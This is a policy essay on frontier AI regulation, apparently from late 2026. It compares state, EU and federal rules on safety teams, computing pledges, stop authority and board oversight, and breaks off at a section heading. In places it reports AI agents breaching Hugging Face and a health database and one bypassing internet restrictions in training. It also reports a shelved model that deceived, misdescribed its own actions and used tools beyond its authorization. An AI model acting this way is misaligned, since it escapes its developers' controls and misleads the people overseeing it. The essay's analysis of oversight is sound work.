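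The 30-day deadline for publishing changes to a framework leaves a gap. Suppose a company removes its safety officer's veto on March 1, releases a model over her objection on March 3 and publishes the revised framework on March 31. The company could argue that it met the deadline and that the revised framework already applied to the release. The attorney general could reply that the old framework was still binding on March 3 because it was the only one the public could read. The text does not clearly settle which framework applied. The transparency report would be a bigger problem for the company, because it is due at or before the release and must summarize the steps the company took to fulfill its framework. An accurate report could hardly avoid revealing that the veto had been removed.

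A developer can retreat from a promise, but it must do so publicly and give a reason. That may deter some retreats, particularly if employees or customers care about the promise, but it is unlikely to stop a developer that believes its competitors are about to overtake it. The public may also not see the whole change, because a developer can redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

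### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI company staff, describes two main differences from the California law. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of the 15 days California generally allows, and their frameworks must be more detailed.

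The extra detail may be the more important difference for internal governance. A company that has to explain exactly how it decides on a release will find it harder to rely on a vague phrase like "appropriate oversight", and a court can more easily tell whether the company did what it said. But the company still chooses the procedure. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

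Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a frontier safety bill, in 2026. Shortly afterward, two members of Congress released the draft federal legislation that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) examines. One of them, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related state statutes in her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of her later bill.

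These laws probably resemble one another because they follow industry practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies which covers developments through June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed to win enough support, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This helps explain why the statutes rely so heavily on frameworks, which the leading companies were already writing. It also limits what the laws can achieve on their own, since they do more to hold companies to their existing promises than to make them promise more.

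### The European Code and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce severe risks if they offer a model in the EU that was trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act can cover companies that California's law does not. Most of the detail about how these companies should organize themselves is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

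OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must show the Commission that it meets its legal duties by other adequate means. Kodama and Chen note that such companies can expect more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

The Code's requirements for safety teams go beyond anything in SB 53. Signatories must give their risk management staff appropriate resources, keep them independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. They must also allow open challenge to decisions about risk. Model evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, and enough time before release. The Code recommends at least twenty business days.

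"Appropriate" and "adequate" set minimums without specifying numbers. The Commission can therefore argue that a particular team is too small, while California's attorney general could do so only if the company's own framework had promised a larger one. But a company can always argue that its team is adequate, and nobody has established how many people it takes to manage the risk of misalignment.

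Signatories to the Code also commit to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company, including oversight by its management body, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This comes close to a duty to stop, but the company judges the risks itself, under criteria it wrote, and the Code gives no named officer a veto. Companies must keep channels for raising concerns, may not retaliate against staff who take evidence of severe risks to the authorities, and must remind workers every year of the policy that protects them.

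Signatories report to the AI Office on how they assessed and reduced each model's risks, but the Code does not require a full record of alignment research. Its incident reports reveal more about management because they must trace the chain of events, analyze the root cause and describe any corrective measures. If on-call staff had dismissed an alert, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026, a proper analysis should include that. California requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and a company could provide all of that without mentioning the alert.

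The two systems also define incidents differently. The Code requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. A break-in by AI agents that injures nobody may fall outside California's definition. It would count if the agents had deceived their developer to subvert its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behavior. If the break-in doesn't count, the state might never learn of the management failure behind it.

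The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine is $150 million. Unlike California's penalty, that is large enough to affect a decision about when to release a model.

### The White House Accord

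On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is more specific about company structure than SB 53, but it is not law. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes from the published text. First, each company will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment. Second, it will "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. Fourth, the company will designate an "independent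 committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from the teams and auditors and ensure that someone fixes the problems.

This is a form of internal audit. It covers training, which SB 53's list of governance subjects mostly omits, and it explicitly mentions alignment. But "empower" could mean anything from dashboard access to a veto, and the four layers do not include a power to halt a training run. They also set no deadline for reporting a warning sign to the committee and do not require a record of alignment research. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the document does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

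The accord could gain some legal force indirectly. If a signatory wrote the four layers into its California framework, it would have to follow them or face a penalty. If it falsely claimed to have set up the board committee, it might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. Both routes depend on what the company chooses to publish. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves.

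### The instruments compared

The table shows where each instrument stood in early December 2026. "Framework" means the company chooses its own commitments and must then keep them.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice and AI Act (EU) | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Code in use since August 2025, enforcement due from August 2026 | Signed September 29, 2026 | Not passed |
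| Main duties fall on | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53 | Providers above $10^{25}$ operations; the Code covers signatories | Six signatories | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations, with higher tiers by revenue and AI spending |
| Safety team | Framework | Framework, in more detail | Appropriate resources and independence | An empowered internal team | Framework; outside review of governance at the largest firms |
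| Board | Framework; sees anonymous reports quarterly | Framework | Management body oversees severe risks | Independent committee | Framework |
| Alignment research record | None | None | None, but reports on each model's risks | None | None |
| Escalation | Anonymous internal channel | Framework | Channels for concerns, no retaliation | Reports to the committee, no deadline | Outside verifier refers imminent risks within 72 hours |
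| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission | None | US attorney general and participating states |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

SB 53 and the Code set no minimums for safety staff, safety budgets or the share of computing power used for safety work. Neither requires a company to give stop authority to a named person or body inside it. The two differences that Kodama and Chen identify in the RAISE Act would not change this. Conditions that state attorneys general set for OpenAI's board come closer, but they bind only that company.

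A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 even if its safety team is tiny and powerless, as long as it is candid about this in its framework and keeps the promises it makes there. In Europe, however, the Commission could find the team's resources inappropriate.

### The federal bills

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of December 2, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The most developed proposal on how frontier developers organize themselves is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

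The bill would apply SB 53's central duty to large developers, requiring them to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. The spending threshold resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, but the bill also keeps a computing threshold.

It would go further than SB 53 in two ways. First, a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer comply just by accurately describing weak governance. The summary from Trahan's office does not specify whether those minimums would cover staffing or the power to stop a release. Second, every large developer would undergo an annual independent audit of its compliance, so the authorities would not have to wait for a whistleblower.

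"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have the adequacy of their governance and safeguards judged by a licensed outside verifier. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, auditors would check whether large developers comply with their frameworks, but those developers would not have to show that their safety practices are adequate.

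The bill defines mitigation as adequate if it is enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. For misalignment, the verifier would have to estimate a probability that nobody knows how to measure, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the same model. A verifier could still identify bad governance, such as a company that has no way to act on a severe alert.

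If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order and up to 90 days under a final one. The Secretary could renew the final order on a new finding. This procedure would give the power to stop work to the government. An officer inside the company could act sooner and on weaker evidence, but nothing requires the company to give an officer this power.

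Other members of Congress have also focused on the power to stop AI development or shut down systems. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress had established a federal safety agency. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards. As the survey describes them, these proposals rely on government orders, technical capabilities or personal liability, and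 none gives a company's own safety staff the authority to halt its work.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The changes would reportedly include disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

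Trahan has also changed how the bill would treat state law. The original version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and its drafters aimed that clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, under the outline she released on November 19, state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. She had not yet published the full text. If the final bill keeps this change, a state could still require a minimum safety staff or an officer with the power to stop a release, even if Congress required neither. Under the original clause, a developer could have argued that such a rule amounted to an auditing or transparency obligation, leaving a court to decide.

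## Can a law give a safety team enough people and power?

A state that wanted to go beyond SB 53 and set minimums for safety teams would first have to decide what to measure. A minimum number of people would not be enough, because even a large team can do little without authority, computing power or access to the models. The table lists eight things a law could require, with a way to check each one and a way an unwilling company could comply in name only.

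| Requirement | How an inspector could check it | How a company could comply in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Payroll records and interviews about daily work | Relabel product staff as safety staff |
| Budget | Audited accounts | Charge legal or customer support costs to safety |
| Share of computing power | Logs of which projects used which chips | Count ordinary product training as safety work |
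| Seniority | Pay, rank and attendance at launch meetings | Award a grand title with no decisions attached |
| Reporting line | Records of direct meetings with the board | Report to the board while the chief executive sets pay and budget |
| Access to models | Account permissions and access logs | Open up the finished model days before launch, but no earlier versions |
| Protection from dismissal | Contracts and the reasons for each departure | Keep the person and dissolve the team |
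| Stop authority | Written powers, drills and a log of every use and override | Let the chief executive cancel a stop in private |

An inspector can get a fairly clear answer from an access log or an employment contract. The inspector can also get exact figures for headcount, budgets and computing power, but these depend on what the company counts as safety work.

Suppose a law required 5% of a developer's 2,000 technical staff to work on safety. A company with 40 alignment researchers would be 60 people short. If it also employed 60 engineers who filter spam and block abusive prompts, it could move them into the safety department on paper and comply without hiring anyone. It could truthfully call them safety staff, because they do make the product safer. A law aimed at misalignment would have to count only people who spend most of their time working on that problem, and inspectors would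 have to check what work they do.

A team's name is a poor guide to what its members work on. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls OpenAI's mission alignment team the successor to Superalignment, the company's best-known alignment research group. But according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the newer team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. A regulator who relied on the name might have counted the team's seven employees as alignment researchers.

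### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Computing power was central to the plan because the team hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale.

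OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received close to the promised share of computing power. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more chips between budgets. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

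Most sources said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. One said the problems had existed from the beginning. Sutskever never returned to work after that, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its chips. A legal entitlement would be most useful when a team has nobody with that influence.

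The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The promise also had several possible meanings, so it is hard to say whether the company broke it. One source said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%.

To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, for a total of 1,500 over four years. The figures are invented:

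| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of each year's computing | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

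The last reading gives researchers 15 times as much as the first, although the wording of the announcement does not really support it. Under the second reading, researchers could go three years with almost nothing while the company stayed on schedule. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim that it has time to deliver.

OpenAI also broadened the purpose of its pledge. Senators asked in a letter whether the company would honor its commitment to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then described the commitment, in a post that NDTV reproduced, as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute, but only to superintelligence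 alignment, and had described the new team's work as additional to existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT. Under the broader version, OpenAI could count toward the 20% much of the safety work it would have done anyway.

A law could fix the base, the period and the kinds of work that qualify. It could also require the company to record every chip request from safety staff that managers refused. Such a record would have exposed Superalignment's difficulties within a quarter or two. Defining the qualifying work would be harder. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could plausibly describe much of its ordinary training as alignment work.

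### Protecting people and dissolving teams

Between the end of Superalignment and late 2024, OpenAI lost many of the people a headcount rule would have counted. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI then disbanded its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October. According to Courthouse News, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that she left at the end of that year after the company disbanded two safety teams.

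Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed borrowing protections from bodies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and whose funding does not depend on Congress. At the time, OpenAI's board relied on the company's safety advisory group to learn about dangers, but the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they had no protection from removal. Caputo suggested that the board should ratify appointments, members should be protected from removal, and the company should set aside money for their work that did not depend on its growth.

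These are sensible protections, but a company can weaken a safety team without dismissing anyone. When OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team in early 2026, it moved the staff to other teams and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. A rule against dismissal would not have applied, so the law would also have to cover reorganizations, for example by requiring the board to approve any change that abolishes a safety team or moves its leader.

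Dismissals for misconduct would raise a different problem. According to *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with outsiders. If they did share it, most protection rules would allow the company to dismiss them. But a company could use such an allegation as a pretext, so somebody outside the management chain would have to review the evidence.

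OpenAI continued to reorganize in the summer of 2026. In July Mark Chen, its chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company. *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* (Palazzolo and Efrati) reported that Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and data centers. By mid-August Achiam had also left, along with the head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

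The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts describe senior people handling separate risks, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. A court would face the same question if a law required the company to "maintain" one.

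Chen explained OpenAI's July merger by telling staff that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Holmes had argued for integration after the 2024 changes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while accepting that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model will probably notice problems sooner than a separate department that sees the model just before launch. But if their manager is also responsible for delivering the model, they may find it harder to insist on a delay. A law could let most safety staff work inside research but require a small group outside it with the power to stop a project.

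Few developers have committed to anything like that in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a median score of 0% for having an executive risk officer, and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Anthropic's officer has had considerable standing, since in 2024 the company gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is hard for colleagues to ignore, but also has a great deal to lose if the company falls behind.

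Less is publicly known about how other developers' teams changed in 2025 and 2026, so OpenAI's record may not be typical. Anthropic has also lost safety-minded staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon afterward. He wrote that the company's "culture is broken" and that frontier developers should operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where layers of safeguards catch individual mistakes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he also argued new laws would not be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's objection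 is serious for anyone drafting a staffing rule, because a company could fully staff its safety department and still sprint from one launch to the next, as he describes.

### Who stopped work in 2026

The same summer, however, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work they could have continued. These decisions are the best available evidence on whether a developer's safety staff can make it stop work.

OpenAI's first major pause followed the Hugging Face breach. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. For several weeks, Anthropic stopped using some higher-risk training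 environments, the simulated tasks that models learn from, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

In late September, after an agent bypassed internet restrictions during a training run, OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. It announced the pauses as company decisions and did not credit a particular safety officer, so the public cannot tell whether safety staff ordered them, persuaded senior executives to order them, or carried out a decision the executives had already made.

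The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better documented. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but researchers flagged problems during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor, but it was more deceptive. It sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and it tried to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Jain said that it did worse than the earlier version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

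*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. Jain publicly explained the decision to shelve the release but may not have made it. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a committee of OpenAI's board has the final say on releases.

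It is unclear how much credit outside pressure deserves, but OpenAI was under a lot of it. By the end of September, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database, 42 state attorneys general had opened an investigation, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's leaders had called for slower development, and Altman had agreed. The planned stock listing could have pushed OpenAI toward more caution or less, since investors dislike scandals but like new products.

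OpenAI's decisions before and after the breach suggest that the pressure mattered. In June, when almost nobody outside OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, on-call staff received an alert and advised against stopping the evaluation. After the breach became public, the company suspended far more valuable work. But OpenAI also learned from the breach how dangerous its agents could be, and it might have become more cautious even if the public had never found out. These two explanations are hard to separate, but the breach and the reaction to it were probably the main reasons for the training pauses.

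Internal authority more plausibly explains the shelved release. Outsiders did not know how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved in testing, so OpenAI could have released it and defended the results later. The decision also came two months after the merger of safety and research, which suggests that an integrated safety team can sometimes block a launch. But the sacrifice was limited, because customers already had a strong new model in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing less than a month earlier. Cancelling a public release also does not by itself prevent a company from using the model internally.

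Nobody has documented a company stopping its most valuable model when competitors were ahead and no scandal was in the news. Such a case would be more revealing, and its absence is the best argument for putting the authority to stop a model into law, because internal authority that works mainly after a public breach will come too late for the first serious failure.

### NASA's independent engineers

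NASA gave engineers formal independence after the space shuttle Columbia disaster and then had to decide what to do when they objected. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing its seven astronauts.

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had been required to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally managers would have had to show that it was safe. The same managers were responsible for the schedule, the budget and exceptions to technical requirements. The board recommended that an independent technical authority take over those requirements and exceptions. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost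 or schedule.

NASA created the authority under its chief engineer before the shuttle flew again in July 2005, and later moved much of it to engineers at its field centers. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA fixed a remaining foam hazard. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. Both men accepted that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and they did not appeal. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

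So even after the reform, independent officials could formally object to the launch but could not veto it. Their objection still put some pressure on Griffin, who had to overrule two named people and explain why. An AI law without a veto could create the same pressure by requiring a chief executive to record every override and send the reasons to the regulator.

The shuttle's later safety record cannot settle whether the reform worked. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, after losing two in the first 113. If the risk on each flight had stayed at that earlier rate, the chance of 22 safe missions would still have been about two in three:

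$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{113}\right)^{22} \approx 0.68$$

NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even if flights had become safer, the improvement could not all be credited to the new authority.

### Risk officers in banks

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied a larger sample, about 70 of the largest US bank holding companies, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (*Journal of Finance*, 2013). They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was one of its five best-paid senior executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

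Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Their profits and share prices also held up better. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with less exposure to extreme losses in the next. These results are encouraging for a rule about seniority because they concern the officer's standing as well as whether the post exists.

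The bank study is weaker evidence that forcing a company to promote its risk officer would make the company safer. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Following the same banks over time helps rule out lasting differences in culture as the explanation, but a bank that became more cautious could reduce its risks and raise the officer's pay at the same time. The index also combines several features, so it can't be used to tell which of them a law should require.

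Pay is still useful for a regulator to check, because companies rarely give large salaries to people they intend to ignore. At an AI developer, the form of pay would matter too. A safety officer whose wealth is mainly company stock might rank high on an index like this one and still have good reason to stay quiet, because stopping a profitable release would lose the officer money.

### The shortage of researchers

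Critics can object that no law can create experienced alignment researchers. If ten developers each had to employ 100 of them next year, they would compete for the same people, raise salaries and draw staff away from universities and government institutes. Developers already sometimes lose staff to each other, as when Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. Those that could not find enough specialists would have an incentive to relabel other employees as alignment researchers.

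The objection is strong against a large headcount requirement that takes effect quickly, but weaker if developers have several years to comply. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it invited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to join, expecting their skills to transfer. A developer already employs many such people and could reassign some, although they would need time to learn the field and the developer's other work would slow.

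Unlike additional staff, access, computing power and the right to stop a project are things the company already has to give. It can open its unfinished models to safety staff the same day and move chips from one project to another within a budget cycle. The Superalignment team had leading researchers but kept losing requests for chips, so getting those chips would have helped it more than another ten colleagues.

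Computing power may also make up for some of the missing people. In the Anthropic study of automated research, AI agents outperformed experienced human researchers on familiar failures. A team with enough computing power could run many such agents. It would still need people to decide which problems to study and to judge results that no benchmark can score, and people who can do this are in the shortest supply.

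One officer can exercise a veto, but that officer must be able to recognize weak evidence and be free to act on it. A small safety team would usually lose the argument if the law made the officer prove that a model was dangerous, as NASA's managers in effect required of the engineers who worried about Columbia. If the developer instead had to satisfy the officer that the model was safe enough to release, the developer would have to find any additional researchers needed.

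## What can a board of directors see and stop?

At most companies, a safety officer's boss can overrule or replace her if she refuses to approve a release. Only the board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive. But outside directors work part-time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

To oversee a severe risk properly, a board needs a committee with a written mandate, which makes particular directors answerable for the risk and keeps it from being left to the end of a crowded agenda. The committee needs information that doesn't come only through the chief executive, and members who understand the evidence or can hire people who do. It also needs the power to block a specific decision, because dismissing a chief executive is so disruptive that directors will seldom do it. If a committee has this power but sees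 only management's slides, it will probably approve whatever management recommends.

### Internal audit

Internal audit is meant to solve the information problem. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes how companies usually divide risk management. The teams that build the product manage its risks day to day, a separate risk staff advises and challenges them, and auditors check both groups and report directly to the board. If a chief risk officer told directors that a model was safe enough to release, the head of audit would tell them how far to trust that judgment, and might warn, for example, that the method behind it was flawed.

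Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's test results might mislead its board. The company may never have run the relevant test, or the results may not carry over to real use. Researchers who want to release a model may explain away a worrying score. A model may behave well only because it is deceiving its testers. Auditors could examine how the company chose its tests and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results. With enough technical skill, they could test for deception themselves.

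Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. A pause costs so much that the people assessing the safeguards have strong incentives to find them adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend these people's meetings, interview them and read the documents. The audit unit could also receive reports from an engineer whose manager has threatened to fire her for raising a concern.

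Some of this requires little knowledge of alignment. Suppose a company's staff dismiss thousands of monitoring alerts a year, and 2% of the dismissals are mistakes. If an auditor rechecks 50 at random and recognizes a mistake when she sees one, her chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

With 150 alerts, the chance rises to about 95%. The board would then have evidence that the alert system fails, and would not need the people who run it to admit this. The board would learn nothing from the sample about dangers that never set off an alert.

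According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), internal auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls, monitoring and incident response) or the way the company makes decisions. Findings about a model become outdated fastest. Major models appear about every 110 days, so a company on that schedule would release three between annual audits. Rules about who makes decisions and how problems are escalated change more slowly, and auditors from other industries already know how to examine them. Many of OpenAI's failures before the Hugging Face breach were in incident response and escalation, where an ordinary auditor could have helped.

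Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The auditors' access could range from organization charts to incident records, logs and code. More access improves audits but also creates more ways for secrets to leak.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognize bad practice. Capture is the most serious problem for a board, because if an auditor's pay and budget depend on the chief executive, the auditor becomes another source of information that the chief executive controls. The need for auditors who can recognize bad practice also limits how much evidence from other industries can show. Studies that Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but auditors know what a false invoice looks like, and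 nobody has a comparable description of a misaligned model.

Schuett found no public sign that frontier developers had an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone independently checked the companies' governance or their compliance with their own frameworks. The European Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for such checks and report the results to the management body, but lets them decide who does the checking. The White House Accord also calls for an internal team that reports to a board committee.

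### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had more legal independence from investors than almost any other board in the industry. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, they owed their duties to its mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive. When they dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

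Testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the company's board struggled to get information. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies, so she is not a neutral witness. But Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, also testified that a series of smaller interactions made her doubt that she could trust him, Courthouse News reported.

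Musk's lawyers also contended that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness for Musk, assuming the allegation was true, said no board could accept such conduct. An auditor who reported to the directors could have checked whether the review took place. It is much less clear that this check would have changed the outcome, and Schuett does not claim it would.

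The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff or Microsoft accept it. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that she had worried about the company "completely blowing up". If the board had been able to hold back a single model until it saw a safety review, it would have risked much less by acting and could have explained the decision to employees more easily.

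### The committee that can halt a release

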